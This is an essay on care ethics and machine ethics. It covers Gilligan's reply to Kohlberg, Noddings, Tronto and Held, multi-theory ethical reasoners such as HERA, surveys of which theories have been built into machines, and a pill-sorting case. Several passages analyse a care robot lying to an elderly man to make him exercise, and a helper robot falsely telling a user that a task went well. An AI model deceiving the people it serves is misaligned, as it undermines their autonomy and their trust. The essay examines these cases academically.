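# Care Ethics in Machine Ethics: Why It Resists Encoding as Rules and Weighted Principles

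## Care ethics and machine ethics: the background

Care ethics is a family of moral theories that puts relationships, dependency and meeting particular people's needs at the centre of morality. Its advocates hold that acting well means noticing and meeting those needs, and they have in mind mostly people one already has some relation to, such as a child, a patient or a neighbour. They usually contrast it with two much older theories. Utilitarianism judges an act by how much good it produces overall, counting everyone's good equally. Kantian ethics, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, asks whether a person acts on a principle that everyone could act on, and whether she treats others as ends in themselves. Feminist ethics became an academic field in the 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Ethics*. Care ethics took shape in the early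 1980s, most directly in reply to a theory of how children learn to reason about right and wrong.

### Gilligan's reply to Kohlberg

Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist and Carol Gilligan's mentor at Harvard, developed that theory. He held that moral reasoning matures through six stages, two at each of three levels. At the lowest level, children understand fairness in terms of their own needs. At the middle level, they look to their society's shared conventions. At the highest, they reason from principles of equality and reciprocity that hold regardless of convention. When Kohlberg later included girls in his studies, they scored significantly lower than boys, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*. Gilligan concluded in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that the scale was at fault because it captured one way of reasoning about morality and gave lower scores to another.

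Gilligan's best-known evidence is a pair of interviews. *Images of Relationship* (Gilligan, 2005), a reprint of the book's second chapter, describes two eleven-year-olds from the same school class, Jake and Amy. Both were bright and articulate, and neither fitted the usual stereotypes, since Amy wanted to become a scientist and Jake preferred English to maths. An interviewer gave each of them a dilemma devised by Kohlberg. A man named Heinz cannot afford a drug that could save his dying wife, and the druggist will not lower the price. Should Heinz steal the drug?

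Jake said yes at once. He explained that a human life is worth more than money, and that the druggist could make his thousand dollars later from rich customers, but Heinz could not get his wife back. He thought Heinz should steal the drug even if he did not love her, and that if he were caught, the judge would probably think he had done the right thing, since laws have mistakes in them. Jake thought the dilemma was "sort of like a math problem with humans". He saw a conflict between life and property, ranked life higher, and expected anyone who reasoned properly to agree.

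Amy's answer sounded evasive. She said Heinz should not steal the drug, but his wife should not die either. Perhaps he could borrow the money. If he stole, he might go to jail, and then his wife might fall ill again with nobody to get her more of the drug. Heinz and the druggist "should really just talk it out". She expected that once the druggist saw what his refusal would do, he would hand over the drug and let Heinz pay later. As the interviewer kept repeating the question, Amy grew less sure of herself. On Kohlberg's scale, she scored a full stage lower than Jake, with a mixture of stages two and three to his mixture of three and four.

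Gilligan argued that Amy was answering a different question. The interviewer was asking whether Heinz should act, and assumed that acting meant stealing. Amy assumed that Heinz must do something for his wife, and was asking what. Jake thought the moral problem was that a property right stood in the way of saving a life, while Amy thought it was the druggist's failure to respond to a dying woman. She therefore looked for a way to get him to respond, or for someone else who would. Gilligan thought Jake was using an ethic of justice and Amy an ethic of care, and she objected to treating the ethic of care as an immature form of the ethic of justice.

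Two interviews cannot show how girls and boys in general reason, and Gilligan did not offer them as proof. By her own account, she picked Amy to expose a problem of interpretation. Critics of her broader claims about women faulted her for narrow samples, such as students at elite colleges, and argued that wider samples give a more mixed picture. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vanessa Siddle Walker and John Snarey point out that the dilemma changes if Heinz is Black, because Black men in the United States face a disproportionate risk of arrest and of stringent penalties. Amy's worry about jail then looks like a sound reading of the facts. The philosophers who took up Gilligan's work did not need her claims about women, only the idea that one can reason coherently about morality by starting from needs and relationships. Amy's interview is a fair illustration of that idea.

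### Noddings, Tronto and Held

Nel Noddings, a philosopher of education, turned the idea into an ethical theory in *Caring* (1984). She analyses caring as a relation between the "one-caring" (the carer) and the "cared-for". In a passage that Aiken reprints in *Feminist Ethics*, a chapter of an open textbook, Noddings begins her account of the carer with engrossment, which means taking in the other person's situation as that person feels it. Someone who asks "How would I feel if that were me?" is projecting herself onto the other, and Noddings wants her to receive the other instead. For instance, a mother who hears her baby cry first shares the feeling that something is wrong and offers comfort, and only then works out what the matter is.

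Noddings pairs engrossment with a motivational shift, in which the carer's energy goes towards the other person and often towards that person's own aims. She gives the example of a lunch with colleagues, including a man for whom she has little professional respect. He starts to talk unguardedly about his time in the wartime navy and how it led him to teaching, and she finds herself feeling what he says he felt. Her opinion of his work does not change, but she is now prepared to care for him, as she was not before. Noddings allows ordinary reasoning about what to do next, but insists that the carer keep returning from the problem to the person, because otherwise she ends up caring about a problem. She also holds that caring is incomplete until the cared-for receives it, and that universal principles cannot tell a carer what to do.

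Noddings pictures each person at the centre of concentric circles, with the people they love in the innermost circle, people they have personal regard for in the next, and strangers further out. In 1984 she thought that obligations weaken with distance, and that we have little obligation to care for distant people when our care has no hope of reaching them. Critics found this parochial because it seems to excuse comfortable people from thinking about the poor in other countries. Noddings later accepted a stronger obligation to distant people but still denied that anyone can care for everybody.

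Joan Tronto, a political scientist, focuses more on the work of care than on the carer's state of mind. Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, repeats a definition that she and Berenice Fisher first published in 1990. Care, on this definition, is everything human beings do as a species to "maintain, continue, and repair" their world, with the aim of living there as well as they can. This world includes their bodies, their selves and their environment. The definition is deliberately broad. Tronto (2016), in *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, counts brain surgery, teaching and detailing a car as care practices, and admits that people who hear the definition are often a little stunned. Some critics object that if nearly every human activity is care, the definition does not distinguish care from anything else.

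For most purposes, the more useful part of Tronto's account is its division of care into four phases, which she developed with Fisher. Tronto pairs each phase with a moral quality that people acquire by practising it. These qualities are the four elements of care.

Caring about is the phase of recognising that a particular person has a need and what that need is. Its element is attentiveness. The need can be hard to identify, since a crying baby may want a bottle or only to be held. Caring for is the phase of accepting that one should meet the need, and its element is responsibility. People in cities who walk past the homeless thinking that somebody should do something have noticed a need but have not taken responsibility for meeting it. Caregiving is the work itself, and it takes competence; someone who has to monitor a patient's blood pressure needs to know how. In the last phase, care-receiving,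 the carer finds out whether the care met the need. Its element is responsiveness, which means adjusting the care to how the cared-for person receives it. A baby or a patient in a coma cannot say whether the care helped, so the carer has to look again at the situation. This often reveals new needs, and the process starts over.

Different people can carry out different phases. Someone who lives in another city may see that his father needs a doctor and leave the arrangements to a social worker. The vocabulary in the literature is not uniform. Noddings uses "caring-for" for hands-on care, whereas Tronto uses "caring for" for taking on the responsibility. Tronto also worries more than Noddings about what goes wrong between carers and the people they care for. She names two standing dangers, paternalism, where carers assume they know better than the people they care for what those people need,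 and parochialism, where carers come to prefer those who are closest to them.

The philosopher Virginia Held defends, up to a point, preferring those who are close. In *The Ethics of Care* (2006), she argued that care ethics is a moral theory in its own right, an alternative to utilitarianism and Kantian ethics and distinct from virtue ethics. Bagnoli's review of the book, also titled *The Ethics of Care*, sets out the five features by which Held defines care ethics. The theory concentrates on the needs of the particular others for whom we take responsibility. It values emotions as a means of understanding what would be best for someone, and it rejects the assumption that moral reasoning improves as it becomes more abstract. Held also wants to redraw the line between private and public life. Lastly, she holds that relationships partly make people who they are, so a moral theory should not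 start from separate individuals. In an earlier paper, *Feminist Ethical Theory* (1999), Held had written that an ethic of care seeks to evaluate relations between persons, whereas other theories concentrate on right action.

Partiality means giving some people's needs more moral importance because of one's relationship to them. Held thinks actual relationships can rightly take precedence over strict impartiality. Common sense partly supports her view. In *Care Ethics*, a defence of the theory, Collins imagines a man who never visits his lonely mother in a rest home, although he lives nearby. Most people would say he has more reason to visit her than to visit the other lonely residents.

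Bagnoli replies that a Kantian can say this as well. Impartiality requires only that anyone who treats people differently be able to point to a relevant difference between them, not that they ignore the people they love. She also complains that Held passes over Kantian philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard and Barbara Herman, who have argued the point at length. The objection seems right as far as it goes. Both sides can tell the man to visit his mother, so the dispute narrows to where his reason comes from. Held thinks the relationship gives him a reason directly, while the Kantian thinks his special treatment of her has to pass a test that applies to everyone alike.

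### Attitude, practice or virtue

These writers do not all mean the same thing by care. Noddings mostly describes it as an attitude of the carer. Tronto describes it as a practice. Held treats it as both a practice and a value, and says the word describes a social relation more than a person's disposition. James Rachels, Raja Halwani and Margaret McLaren, among others, count care as a virtue, like courage or honesty, and care ethics as a kind of virtue ethics. Held and another care ethicist, Eva Feder Kittay, resist this because they fear that talk of virtue hides the fact that care is work, much of which women do for little or no pay.

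Collins compares two cases in which Frank, an ageing father, needs someone to maintain his house. In one, his son Sean does it out of deep and lasting affection. In the other, a social worker, Wanda, does it because it is her job. Wanda would not like to see Frank hurt, but she does not think much about how things go for him. Collins concludes that Wanda cares for Frank without caring much about him, and that Sean's help has a value to Frank that hers lacks. Part of that value is practical, since affection tends to make people notice details. Sean's attitude also indicates that he loves his father, and this would give his help extra value even if Wanda noticed just as much.

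Collins defines an action as caring if the agent intends, perhaps only tacitly, to fulfil interests that she perceives the recipient to have. Even a boy who wraps a rock in a blanket and hushes people while it "sleeps" is caring for the rock, although not very well. The moral value of a caring action depends, for Collins, on how well it fulfils the recipient's interests, with needs ahead of other interests, and on how strongly the agent intends to fulfil them. Diemut Bubeck, another care theorist, defines care much more narrowly, as meeting someone's need face to face when that person could not possibly meet it alone. She considers the same act a service if the person could manage without help. Bubeck does not require emotional attachment, so Wanda could count as caring under her definition, provided that Frank cannot look after the house himself.

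Whether a machine can care depends largely on which of these accounts one accepts. If care is essentially a feeling for another person, a machine that feels nothing does not care, however useful it may be. If care is a practice, one can at least ask how well the machine carries it out. Collins's account falls between the two because it requires an intention, and it is not obvious what would count as an intention in a machine.

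It is also unclear whether care ethics is a separate theory. Bagnoli poses a dilemma for Held. If care is a practice, the theory may ask too much, since it requires a person to engage personally with an unsustainable web of relationships. If care is a background value that should inform personal relationships, impartial theories can adopt it. Collins concedes that other theorists may accept each of the main claims of care ethics, but she thinks it is set apart by the way it combines those claims and makes them central. She adds that care ethics was never meant to cover the whole of morality, and that duties to keep promises or to leave people alone come from elsewhere. This modest position is probably the easiest to defend, but it means that someone who relies on care ethics will often need another theory as well.

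### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build machines able to take moral considerations into account in their own decisions. It differs from the ethics of technology in general, which is mostly about what people should do with machines, such as whether a hospital should buy a care robot or who is liable when one drops a patient. In machine ethics, the machine itself has to make the choice. For example, when a patient refuses a tablet, a device that gives reminders has to choose whether to wait, ask again or alert a nurse. Each option has a moral side because concern for the patient's health conflicts with the patient's right to refuse.

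One way to build such a machine is top-down. The designer picks an ethical theory and writes it into the machine as general rules, or as duties with numerical weights, and fixes these before any case arises. A more descriptive name for this is principle-based encoding. With weighted duties, the machine gives each possible action *a* a score,

score(*a*) = *w*₁*d*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*d*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ(*a*),

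where *d*ᵢ(*a*) measures how far the action satisfies or violates duty *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that duty. The machine then chooses the action with the highest score. Suppose that truthfulness has weight 3 and sparing people distress has weight 2. A blunt answer that fully satisfies the first duty (+1) and fully violates the second (−1) scores 3 − 2 = 1. A soothing falsehood scores −3 + 2 = −1, so the machine gives the blunt answer. The main alternative is to work bottom-up, which means letting the machine learn from examples of good and bad conduct without giving it the theory in advance. Many designs mix the two.

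A designer who encodes a single ethical theory takes sides in a dispute that philosophers have not settled. To avoid this, some designers build multi-theory reasoners, systems that judge the same situation by several theories. Each theory has its own module, and every module receives the same description of the situation and the same action set, a fixed list of options to judge or choose from. A utilitarian module might give each option a number, while a Kantian module might mark each one as permissible or forbidden. The system can then display the verdicts side by side, or combine them by a vote or a sum weighted by theory. Designers have seldom included a module for care ethics.

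### Sorting pills

A small case can help compare the theories. An older adult is sorting pills into a weekly box, and a helper sits alongside. The helper could be a daughter, a nurse or a robot. The older adult makes one mistake and is frustrated. Should the helper say that it went well? Researchers have used this case in surveys. It is useful because it is ordinary. No one's life depends on the helper's answer, and most people have given or received help in a similar situation.

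A utilitarian would first ask which answer has the best results for everyone it affects. They would weigh comfort, and the chance that an encouraged person will keep managing her own medicine, against the danger of a wrong dose if nobody mentions the mistake.

A Kantian would ask whether "it went well" is a lie. If it is, the good it might do does not settle whether it is right to say it, because the older adult is a rational person entitled to run her own affairs using true information.

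A care ethicist first asks what the woman at the table is frustrated about and what she needs from this helper now. She may hardly mind the misplaced pill but fear that she is losing her independence, or she may want to know exactly which pill it was so that she can move it herself. The helper can find out only by watching her and listening to her, and a daughter who has sat through this every Sunday for a year has more experience to draw on than a nurse on a first visit.

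## What a reasoner with several theories requires of each theory

The modules of a multi-theory reasoner all use the same description of the situation, *S*, and the same action set, *A*. For every action *a* in *A*, module *i* must return a value *v*ᵢ(*S*, *a*), either a permission or a score, which the system then displays or combines with the other modules' values.

This arrangement suits some theories better than others. Each module has to work from a description that somebody else wrote. It has to evaluate every option in *A*, even if the theory's defenders would think that none of them addresses what matters. It also produces only one output, with no way to request more information about *S* or add an option to *A*. Utilitarians have little trouble with this, since they already think of a moral choice as picking the best of the available acts. Care ethicists are less likely to accept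 that moral reasoning starts only after the situation has been described and the options listed.

### HERA and the man who would not exercise

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, present a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents" (HERA) that follows this design closely. Its version of *S* is a causal agency model, which a human engineer writes by hand. The model contains the possible actions and their consequences, each of which is either true or false, and equations for which cause which. The engineer also records what the agent intends by each action and gives each action and consequence a utility, a whole number for how good or bad it is. Each option consists of exactly one action.

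One of their test cases concerns a care robot that has to get Mr Smith, an unmotivated elderly man, to exercise and eat healthy food. The robot could lie to him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails, and in the example this works. The model contains two options, lying and refraining. Lying causes a false belief, which has a utility of −1. The false belief motivates Mr Smith, so he exercises and becomes healthy. His health is the only thing the robot intends, and it has a utility of +5, while his staying unhealthy has a utility of −5.

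Lindner and colleagues apply three principles to this model. The utilitarian principle permits an option if no alternative has a higher total utility. Lying scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores −5, so the principle permits the robot to lie but not to refrain.

The Pareto principle, which comes from economics, permits any option that no other option dominates. One option dominates another if it is better in some respect and worse in none. Lying is better than not lying for Mr Smith's health but worse for the truth of his beliefs, so neither option dominates and the principle permits both.

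The principle of double effect allows harm as a side effect but not as a means. It has five conditions: the act itself is not bad, the agent intends nothing bad, the agent intends something good, nothing bad serves as a means to the good, and the good outweighs the bad. To test the condition about means, HERA switches off the false belief in the model and checks whether the good result disappears. The good result does disappear, because Mr Smith becomes healthy only through the false belief, so the principle forbids the lie. The principle does not apply to refraining, which has no direct consequences in the model.

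| Principle | Lie to Mr Smith | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permitted | forbidden |
| Pareto | permitted | permitted |
| Double effect | forbidden | not applicable |

HERA does not choose between the principles at this point. Lindner and colleagues think that an action is more likely to be acceptable to more people if several principles permit it. They also think that a robot can hesitate when principles disagree and ask humans what they think is right. Their prototype robot, IMMANUEL, explains verdicts aloud, for instance by saying that a lie would use a bad means.

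The library can also handle some uncertainty about what people value. In a toy example, a robot starts with four models, one for each combination of cakes being good or bad and deaths being good or bad, and gives each a probability of 0.25. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, it updates by Bayes' rule and gives a probability of 0.64 to the model in which cakes are good and deaths are bad. The robot has learned something about people's values from their reactions, which a care ethicist should welcome, but its options and the causal links in its models have not changed.

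Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to engineer their models and that the models do not explicitly contain agents. The model represents Mr Smith through a few facts, namely that he has a false belief, is motivated, exercises and is healthy. It has no variable for why he does not want to exercise. He might be in pain, be grieving, or dislike being managed by a robot. Most people who cared about him would want to know the reason before they considered lying to him.

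### Logic frameworks and ways of combining verdicts

Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia divided the work more finely in a 2017 logic framework. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) summarises how it works. An action model computes how agents' actions change the world. A causal model traces which events those actions brought about, so that the system can reason about responsibility. The ethical part then applies principles of "the Good", which concern consequences, and of "the Right", which concern duties. The framework is written in Answer Set Programming, a kind of logic programming in which the programmer states facts and constraints and a solver finds every solution consistent with them. Berreby and her colleagues tried it on a medical scenario as a proof of concept.

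Such a framework lets a designer change the ethical principles without changing the rest. The designer can add any theory that can be written as formulas about events, their causes and their value. Many theories meet this condition, but the designer still has to supply the events.

If a system has to act, it needs some way to get from several verdicts to one. The simplest is priority, where one theory decides and another comes in only when the first leaves the matter open. Morteza Dehghani and colleagues built a system of this kind in 2008. It checks whether a case involves a sacred value, meaning something people refuse to trade off, and if not, it chooses the option with the highest utility. A system can also count votes, or multiply each theory's score by a weight and add up the results:

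*V*(*a*) = *p*₁*v*₁(*S*, *a*) + *p*₂*v*₂(*S*, *a*) + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ(*S*, *a*),

where *p*ᵢ is the weight of theory *i*. These weights differ from the weights on duties in a principle-based encoding, which rank considerations inside a single theory.

If a designer combined HERA's three verdicts on Mr Smith, the method could determine what the robot does. Under a majority vote, the robot lies, since two of the three principles permit lying and only one permits refraining. If double effect has priority, the robot refrains. To use weights, the designer first has to find a common scale, because a permission has no numerical value. If "permitted" counts as 1 and "forbidden" as 0, the utilitarian scores of 4 and −5 are nine points apart, while each of the other principles can contribute a difference of at most one point. With equal weights, the utilitarian scores would decide nearly every case simply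 because of the units. The designer can rescale the scores, but someone who thinks lying is very wrong and someone who thinks it is slightly wrong will want different scales. Tolmeijer and colleagues find no settled answer in the literature to what a system should do when the theories conflict.

### The pill-sorting case as input

The case of the older adult sorting pills comes from a survey by Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*. They studied when people would accept deception that keeps someone engaged in the task. A hundred members of the public answered yes or no. Twenty-two ethics experts answered yes, no or "uncertain" under each of several formal theories, including the ethics of care. On pill sorting, 22% of the experts' responses were "uncertain", and Chen and colleagues left these out of their analysis.

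The interface can represent their question directly. *S* describes an older adult who has made one mistake in sorting pills and is frustrated. *A* contains two actions, saying that it went well and not saying so. Suppose that a utilitarian module assigns +2 to the comfort of hearing that it went well and −5 to the risk from an uncorrected mistake. Saying so then scores −3, and not saying so scores 0. A Kantian module classifies the statement as a lie and forbids it. A care ethicist who had to pick one of the two actions might well agree with both modules.

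But she would probably want to find out first what is upsetting the woman, and *A* does not include that option. The loans and conversations Amy suggested were not among the interviewer's options either.

A designer could partly fix this by adding a third option, "ask her what is bothering her", and having every module evaluate it. HERA accepts any number of options, and a utilitarian module might also rate the question highly, since better information usually leads to better results.

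In HERA, a human engineer has to supply the option beforehand, and an engineer who has framed the case as one about deception may not think of it. Also, once the woman has replied, *S* is out of date and *A* may be too. If she is afraid of losing her independence, the helper might do best to let her find the mistake herself. If her eyes are tired, they could stop for an hour. The modules can evaluate these new options only once the engineer has added them.

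### How rare care ethics is

Tolmeijer and colleagues made the most careful count of which ethical theories people have built into machines. They searched eight databases, followed up related work, and ended up with 49 papers. Two philosophers and a computer scientist then classified each paper by the type of ethical theory it implements.

| Type of theory | Entries |
|---|---|
| Deontological (duties and rules, including Kantian ethics) | 15 |
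| Consequentialist (including utilitarianism) | 9 |
| Particularist | 2 |
| Hybrid | 12 |
| Configurable by the user | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 8 |
| Virtue ethics alone | 0 |

The entries add up to 50 because one paper describes two systems and appears twice. Particularists, who deny that moral judgement depends on general principles, account for two entries. One theory dominates in seven of the twelve hybrids, and in six of those it is deontological. Virtue ethics occurs only in combination with other theories.

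The survey has no category for care ethics, and none of the paper descriptions in its appendix mentions it, so no system based on care ethics appears to have been classified under another label. The word "care" appears in the appendix only in reference to the settings where machines work, and those machines use other ethical approaches. A system called EthEl oversees patients' medication using principles from biomedical ethics. Another system mediates between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers using obligations and prohibitions, including a rule about yelling. The Utilibot is a proposed household robot that maximises expected utility, and CareBot is a simulated home-care assistant whose designers suggest adding Kantian rules. Because the survey left out purely theoretical papers, someone may have proposed a care ethics machine without saying how to build it.

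Other reviews give a similar picture, although each has a feature that would make care ethics easy to miss. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 computer science papers and sorted them under twelve principles. These include deontology, utilitarianism and envy-freeness, the requirement that nobody should prefer another person's share to their own, but not care ethics. However, Woodgate and Ajmeri define ethical principles as "operationalizable rules inferred from philosophical theories", which would make it hard to include a theory whose advocates distrust general rules. Their search terms also included "deontology", "consequentialism", "utilitarianism" and "egalitarianism" by name, while work on care ethics could be found only through the general word "ethics", as work on virtue ethics was.

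*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) is a newer systematic review, covering systems that learn from rewards by trial and error. It lists 11 distinct papers as consequentialist, 12 as deontological and 4 as virtue ethics. Another 13 rely on the values of human experts, and 5 are unspecified. (The review gives its sample size as 62 papers in one place and 48 in another.) Again, care ethics has no row. Most of the papers do not state their ethics, so the reviewers had to infer it, and they generally counted a paper as consequentialist if it did not mention rules or norms. They could easily have counted a system that rewarded a robot for meeting someone's needs as consequentialist.

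The pattern continues in tests of language models. *MoReBench* (2025) is a benchmark for moral reasoning with 1,000 scenarios. Its more than 23,000 criteria for marking a model's reasoning were written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. A companion set of 150 scenarios tests whether models can reason within a given theory, with 30 scenarios each for Kantian deontology, Jeremy Bentham's act utilitarianism, Aristotle's virtue ethics, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism and David Gauthier's contractarianism. Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and Gauthier asks which rules self-interested people would agree to in a bargain. The set therefore includes two theories based on agreement but leaves out care ethics.

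Researchers reuse such lists. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) adopt the five theories from *MoReBench* and call them "canonical". They use a language model to score each step of another model's moral reasoning, and the scorer must divide exactly 100 points among the five. Care ethics is not one of them, so if a model reasons that a grieving friend needs company more than advice, the points have to go to virtue ethics or the other listed theories. Contractarianism consistently gets few points, but the results can't show whether care ethics would have got more.

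### Explanations that do not depend on philosophy

These counts show that designers have neglected care ethics, but they don't establish that it cannot be built into a module. Designers might have neglected it for several less philosophical reasons.

One explanation is that people who build these systems learn ethics from a textbook triad of consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Tolmeijer and colleagues call this three-way distinction commonplace. *ApplE* (2025), which proposes a structured vocabulary for applied ethics, reports that most computer models of ethics refer to these three approaches. *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics and the European Union* (2026) selects the same three as "canonically distinct" for a comparison with the EU's AI Act. The triad probably explains much about the categories in surveys, but less about what people build. Virtue ethics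 belongs to the triad, yet no system in the 2020 survey used it alone. HERA includes a principle from economics, and *MoReBench* adds two theories of agreement. When designers have looked outside the triad, they have mostly not picked care ethics.

General rules are also easier to program, and this explanation fits the older systems better. Tolmeijer and colleagues use it to explain why particularism is so rare, and they think virtue ethics is too high-level to apply easily. Vishwanath and colleagues say deontological and consequentialist approaches are arguably easier to codify. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) calls consequentialism the most straightforward starting point for computation. Logical reasoning was the most common technology in the 2020 survey, and only about a tenth of the papers relied purely on learning.

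Even the theories that are easier to code present difficulties. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that every exception makes a rule longer, and that consequences are hard to identify and measure. Ease of coding also cannot explain why *MoReBench* leaves out care ethics, since the model there receives the theory as a written instruction and nobody has to program it. Some other language-model systems do list care ethics.

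The choice of test cases also seems to affect which theories designers select. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, found that researchers discussed how to evaluate their implementations more than which theory to implement, and that they often treated a system as a success if it resolved a dilemma in a particular way. HERA's designers used the case of Mr Smith, a runaway trolley and an overloaded boat, and they say they chose their three principles because these lead to different evaluations of the three dilemmas. When a dilemma has only two options, a theory adds to the comparison if it picks a different option from its rivals. A care ethicist who would rather look for another option gets no credit for doing so in such a test. *MoReBench* also gives each dilemma two action choices, although it marks the reasoning and not the choice. Designers can still include care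 ethics when they use dilemmas, as Chen and colleagues did with a yes-or-no question.

The lack of agreed right answers is a weaker explanation for why care ethics is rare. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks for ethical machines and no consensus on the correct output, and over half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one. But every theory has this problem, so it can explain the rarity of care ethics only if it affects care ethics more than the others, and perhaps it does. A designer who has written down rules can prove that the machine obeys them, even if nobody agrees that they are the right rules. About half of the systems with a formal evaluation used some kind of proof. It is harder to say what someone would have to prove to establish that care was good, since whether the care met the need depends partly on how the person receives it.

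One can mark moral reasoning without agreeing on the answer. For *MoReBench*, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for one conclusion in each of 30 cases, and another group did the same for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, and the difference was not statistically significant. Nothing in the method would prevent experts from writing criteria for care ethics.

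The best explanation seems to be that older systems omitted care ethics because other theories were easier to code, and newer benchmarks omitted it because they reused existing lists of theories. The evidence is thin, since hardly any designers say why they left it out.

### Virtue ethics as a comparison

Defenders of virtue ethics raise a similar objection to rules. They judge conduct by the character it expresses, and they hold that a good person sees what a situation calls for without deriving it from a code. Ramanayake and Nallur write in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) that virtue ethics was still the least examined approach in the field, and that it is by nature imprecise and uncodifiable. They then describe a simulated elder-care robot inspired by it.

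The robot reminds a resident to take medicine. The resident snoozes the reminder once, then acknowledges it, but does not take the medicine. The robot can now report this to a care worker, record it and reset the timer, or remind the resident again.

A rule module checks each option against two fixed rules: obey the user, and report a resident who acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. Another module estimates how each option affects the resident's wellbeing and autonomy. For autonomy, obeying an instruction scores 1, recording the missed dose scores 0.5, and reporting it scores −0.7. Each further reminder lowers the autonomy score slightly more than the one before. The wellbeing score depends on how much the medicine matters and how many doses the resident has missed.

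The virtue ethics is in the last module, which can overrule the rules. It stores past cases with the opinions of a practitioner who has over ten years' experience in elder care, and it looks up the three cases most similar to the present one. This stands in for learning from a virtuous person. The robot's character consists of three numbers: how much it favours autonomy, how much it favours wellbeing, and how much risk it will take. The robot may break a rule only if the practitioner's opinions support doing so and the action fits the robot's character.

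Ramanayake and Nallur tested four robots with different characters on six versions of the case. When the medicine was as important as insulin, all four alerted the care worker. When it was a painkiller and the resident had missed no earlier doses, a robot that favoured autonomy and tolerated risk reminded the resident twice more and then only recorded the missed dose, while one that favoured wellbeing eventually alerted the care worker. Two ethicists rated every robot in every version from 1 to 5. Of the 48 ratings, 47 were 3 or higher, and the other was a 2 for a robot that kept asking the resident to take a painkiller. Having only two raters and one simulated dilemma makes this a limited test, and Ramanayake and Nallur say that the system is not meant for real-world use.

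Their robot shows that people can build something based on a theory even if they believe the theory resists codification. Someone could build a care ethics module in much the same way, using cases that an experienced carer has judged. It is less clear what such a module would keep of the theory. A virtue ethicist might object that three numbers represent character poorly. A care ethicist would more likely ask why the resident is not taking the medicine. It may make her feel sick, or she may have trouble opening the packet. The robot cannot find out, because the simulated resident can give it only two instructions, "snooze" and "acknowledge".

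## Attentiveness and responsiveness: moral work before and after a verdict

A multi-theory reasoner starts once somebody has described the situation and stops once each module has returned a verdict. Care ethicists think that much of moral life happens before and after this. For example, someone first has to notice that a woman sorting her pills needs something and work out what, and after a helper has spoken to her, someone has to find out whether it did her any good.

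### Seeing the case before judging it

In the chapter that Aiken reprints, Noddings writes that when a carer turns what she has received from another person into a problem to solve, the carer strips that person's reality of its "complex and bothersome qualities" so that she can think about it. A carer can make up for this by going back to the person, but a module that receives a finished description *S* has only the simplified version.

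Engrossment also differs from diagnosis. In *caring in education*, Noddings says that a carer who merely diagnoses measures the other person against an ideal she has fixed in advance, while an engrossed carer takes in what the person is feeling and trying to express. Noddings's *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring* illustrates the contrast with two kinds of teacher. "Virtue-caring" teachers want the best for their students and work hard for them, but usually decide what every student must learn before meeting any of them. "Relational-caring" teachers listen first and work, at least to some degree, with the needs their students express. A machine with fixed duties towards patients in general may do a lot of good, but much like the virtue-caring teacher, it works from an idea of what people need that was settled before it met them.

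Noddings asks how a carer can know that she has received the other person correctly, and admits that her whole programme depends on the answer. She replies that receiving someone is a matter of feeling and involves no claim to knowledge. She compares it to a pain in the mouth. Someone who takes it for toothache may be wrong about the tooth but not about the pain. Mistakes can arise later, when the carer moves from the feeling to an assessment. This account protects engrossment from error, but the woman at the table is still affected by the assessment. If the helper senses distress and takes it for fear when it is only tiredness, she will respond to the wrong need, however receptive she was.

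Tronto's attentiveness is a more ordinary skill, and people can visibly fail at it. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, quote her as saying that recognising a need will often involve "assuming the position of another person or group", which sounds close to the projection that Noddings rejects. On their reading, Tronto also considers ignoring other people's needs a moral evil in itself. If so, a helper who overlooks the main need in a situation has already gone wrong, even if she then applies a sound rule without any error in reasoning.

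In *Moral perception and particularity* (2010), a chapter first published in the 1990s, the philosopher Lawrence Blum asks how a situation comes to have a particular character for a particular person. He thinks moral philosophers have neglected this question because they habitually focus on rules, choice and right action. Blum draws on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. Katsafanas, in *Nietzsche and Murdoch on the Moral Significance of Perceptual Experience*, attributes to her the view that two people in the same circumstances, attending to the same objects, can have different experiences because they have different concepts. For instance, a helper who knows what it is to humour someone may hear condescension in "it went well" where another helper hears only kindness.

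The pill-sorting case shows how much can depend on this. Suppose a machine uses the weights from the earlier example, 3 for truthfulness and 2 for sparing people distress, to decide whether to say that the sorting went well. One observer writes that an older adult has put a pill in the wrong compartment and is frustrated. Another writes that a woman is filling her own pill box for the first time since her stroke, has put 27 of 28 pills in the right place, and is frustrated about the other one.

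| Description | Say that it went well | Do not say so |
|---|---|---|
| A pill is in the wrong compartment | −3 + 2 = −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 27 of 28 pills are right, on her first attempt since the stroke | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

The machine keeps quiet under the first description, which makes "it went well" false, but says it under the second, which makes it a fair summary of the morning. Yet both descriptions are accurate, and the rules, weights and options are the same. A Kantian module that forbids lies would reverse its verdict too. Whoever wrote the description decided the case by noticing, or failing to notice, what sort of morning it was.

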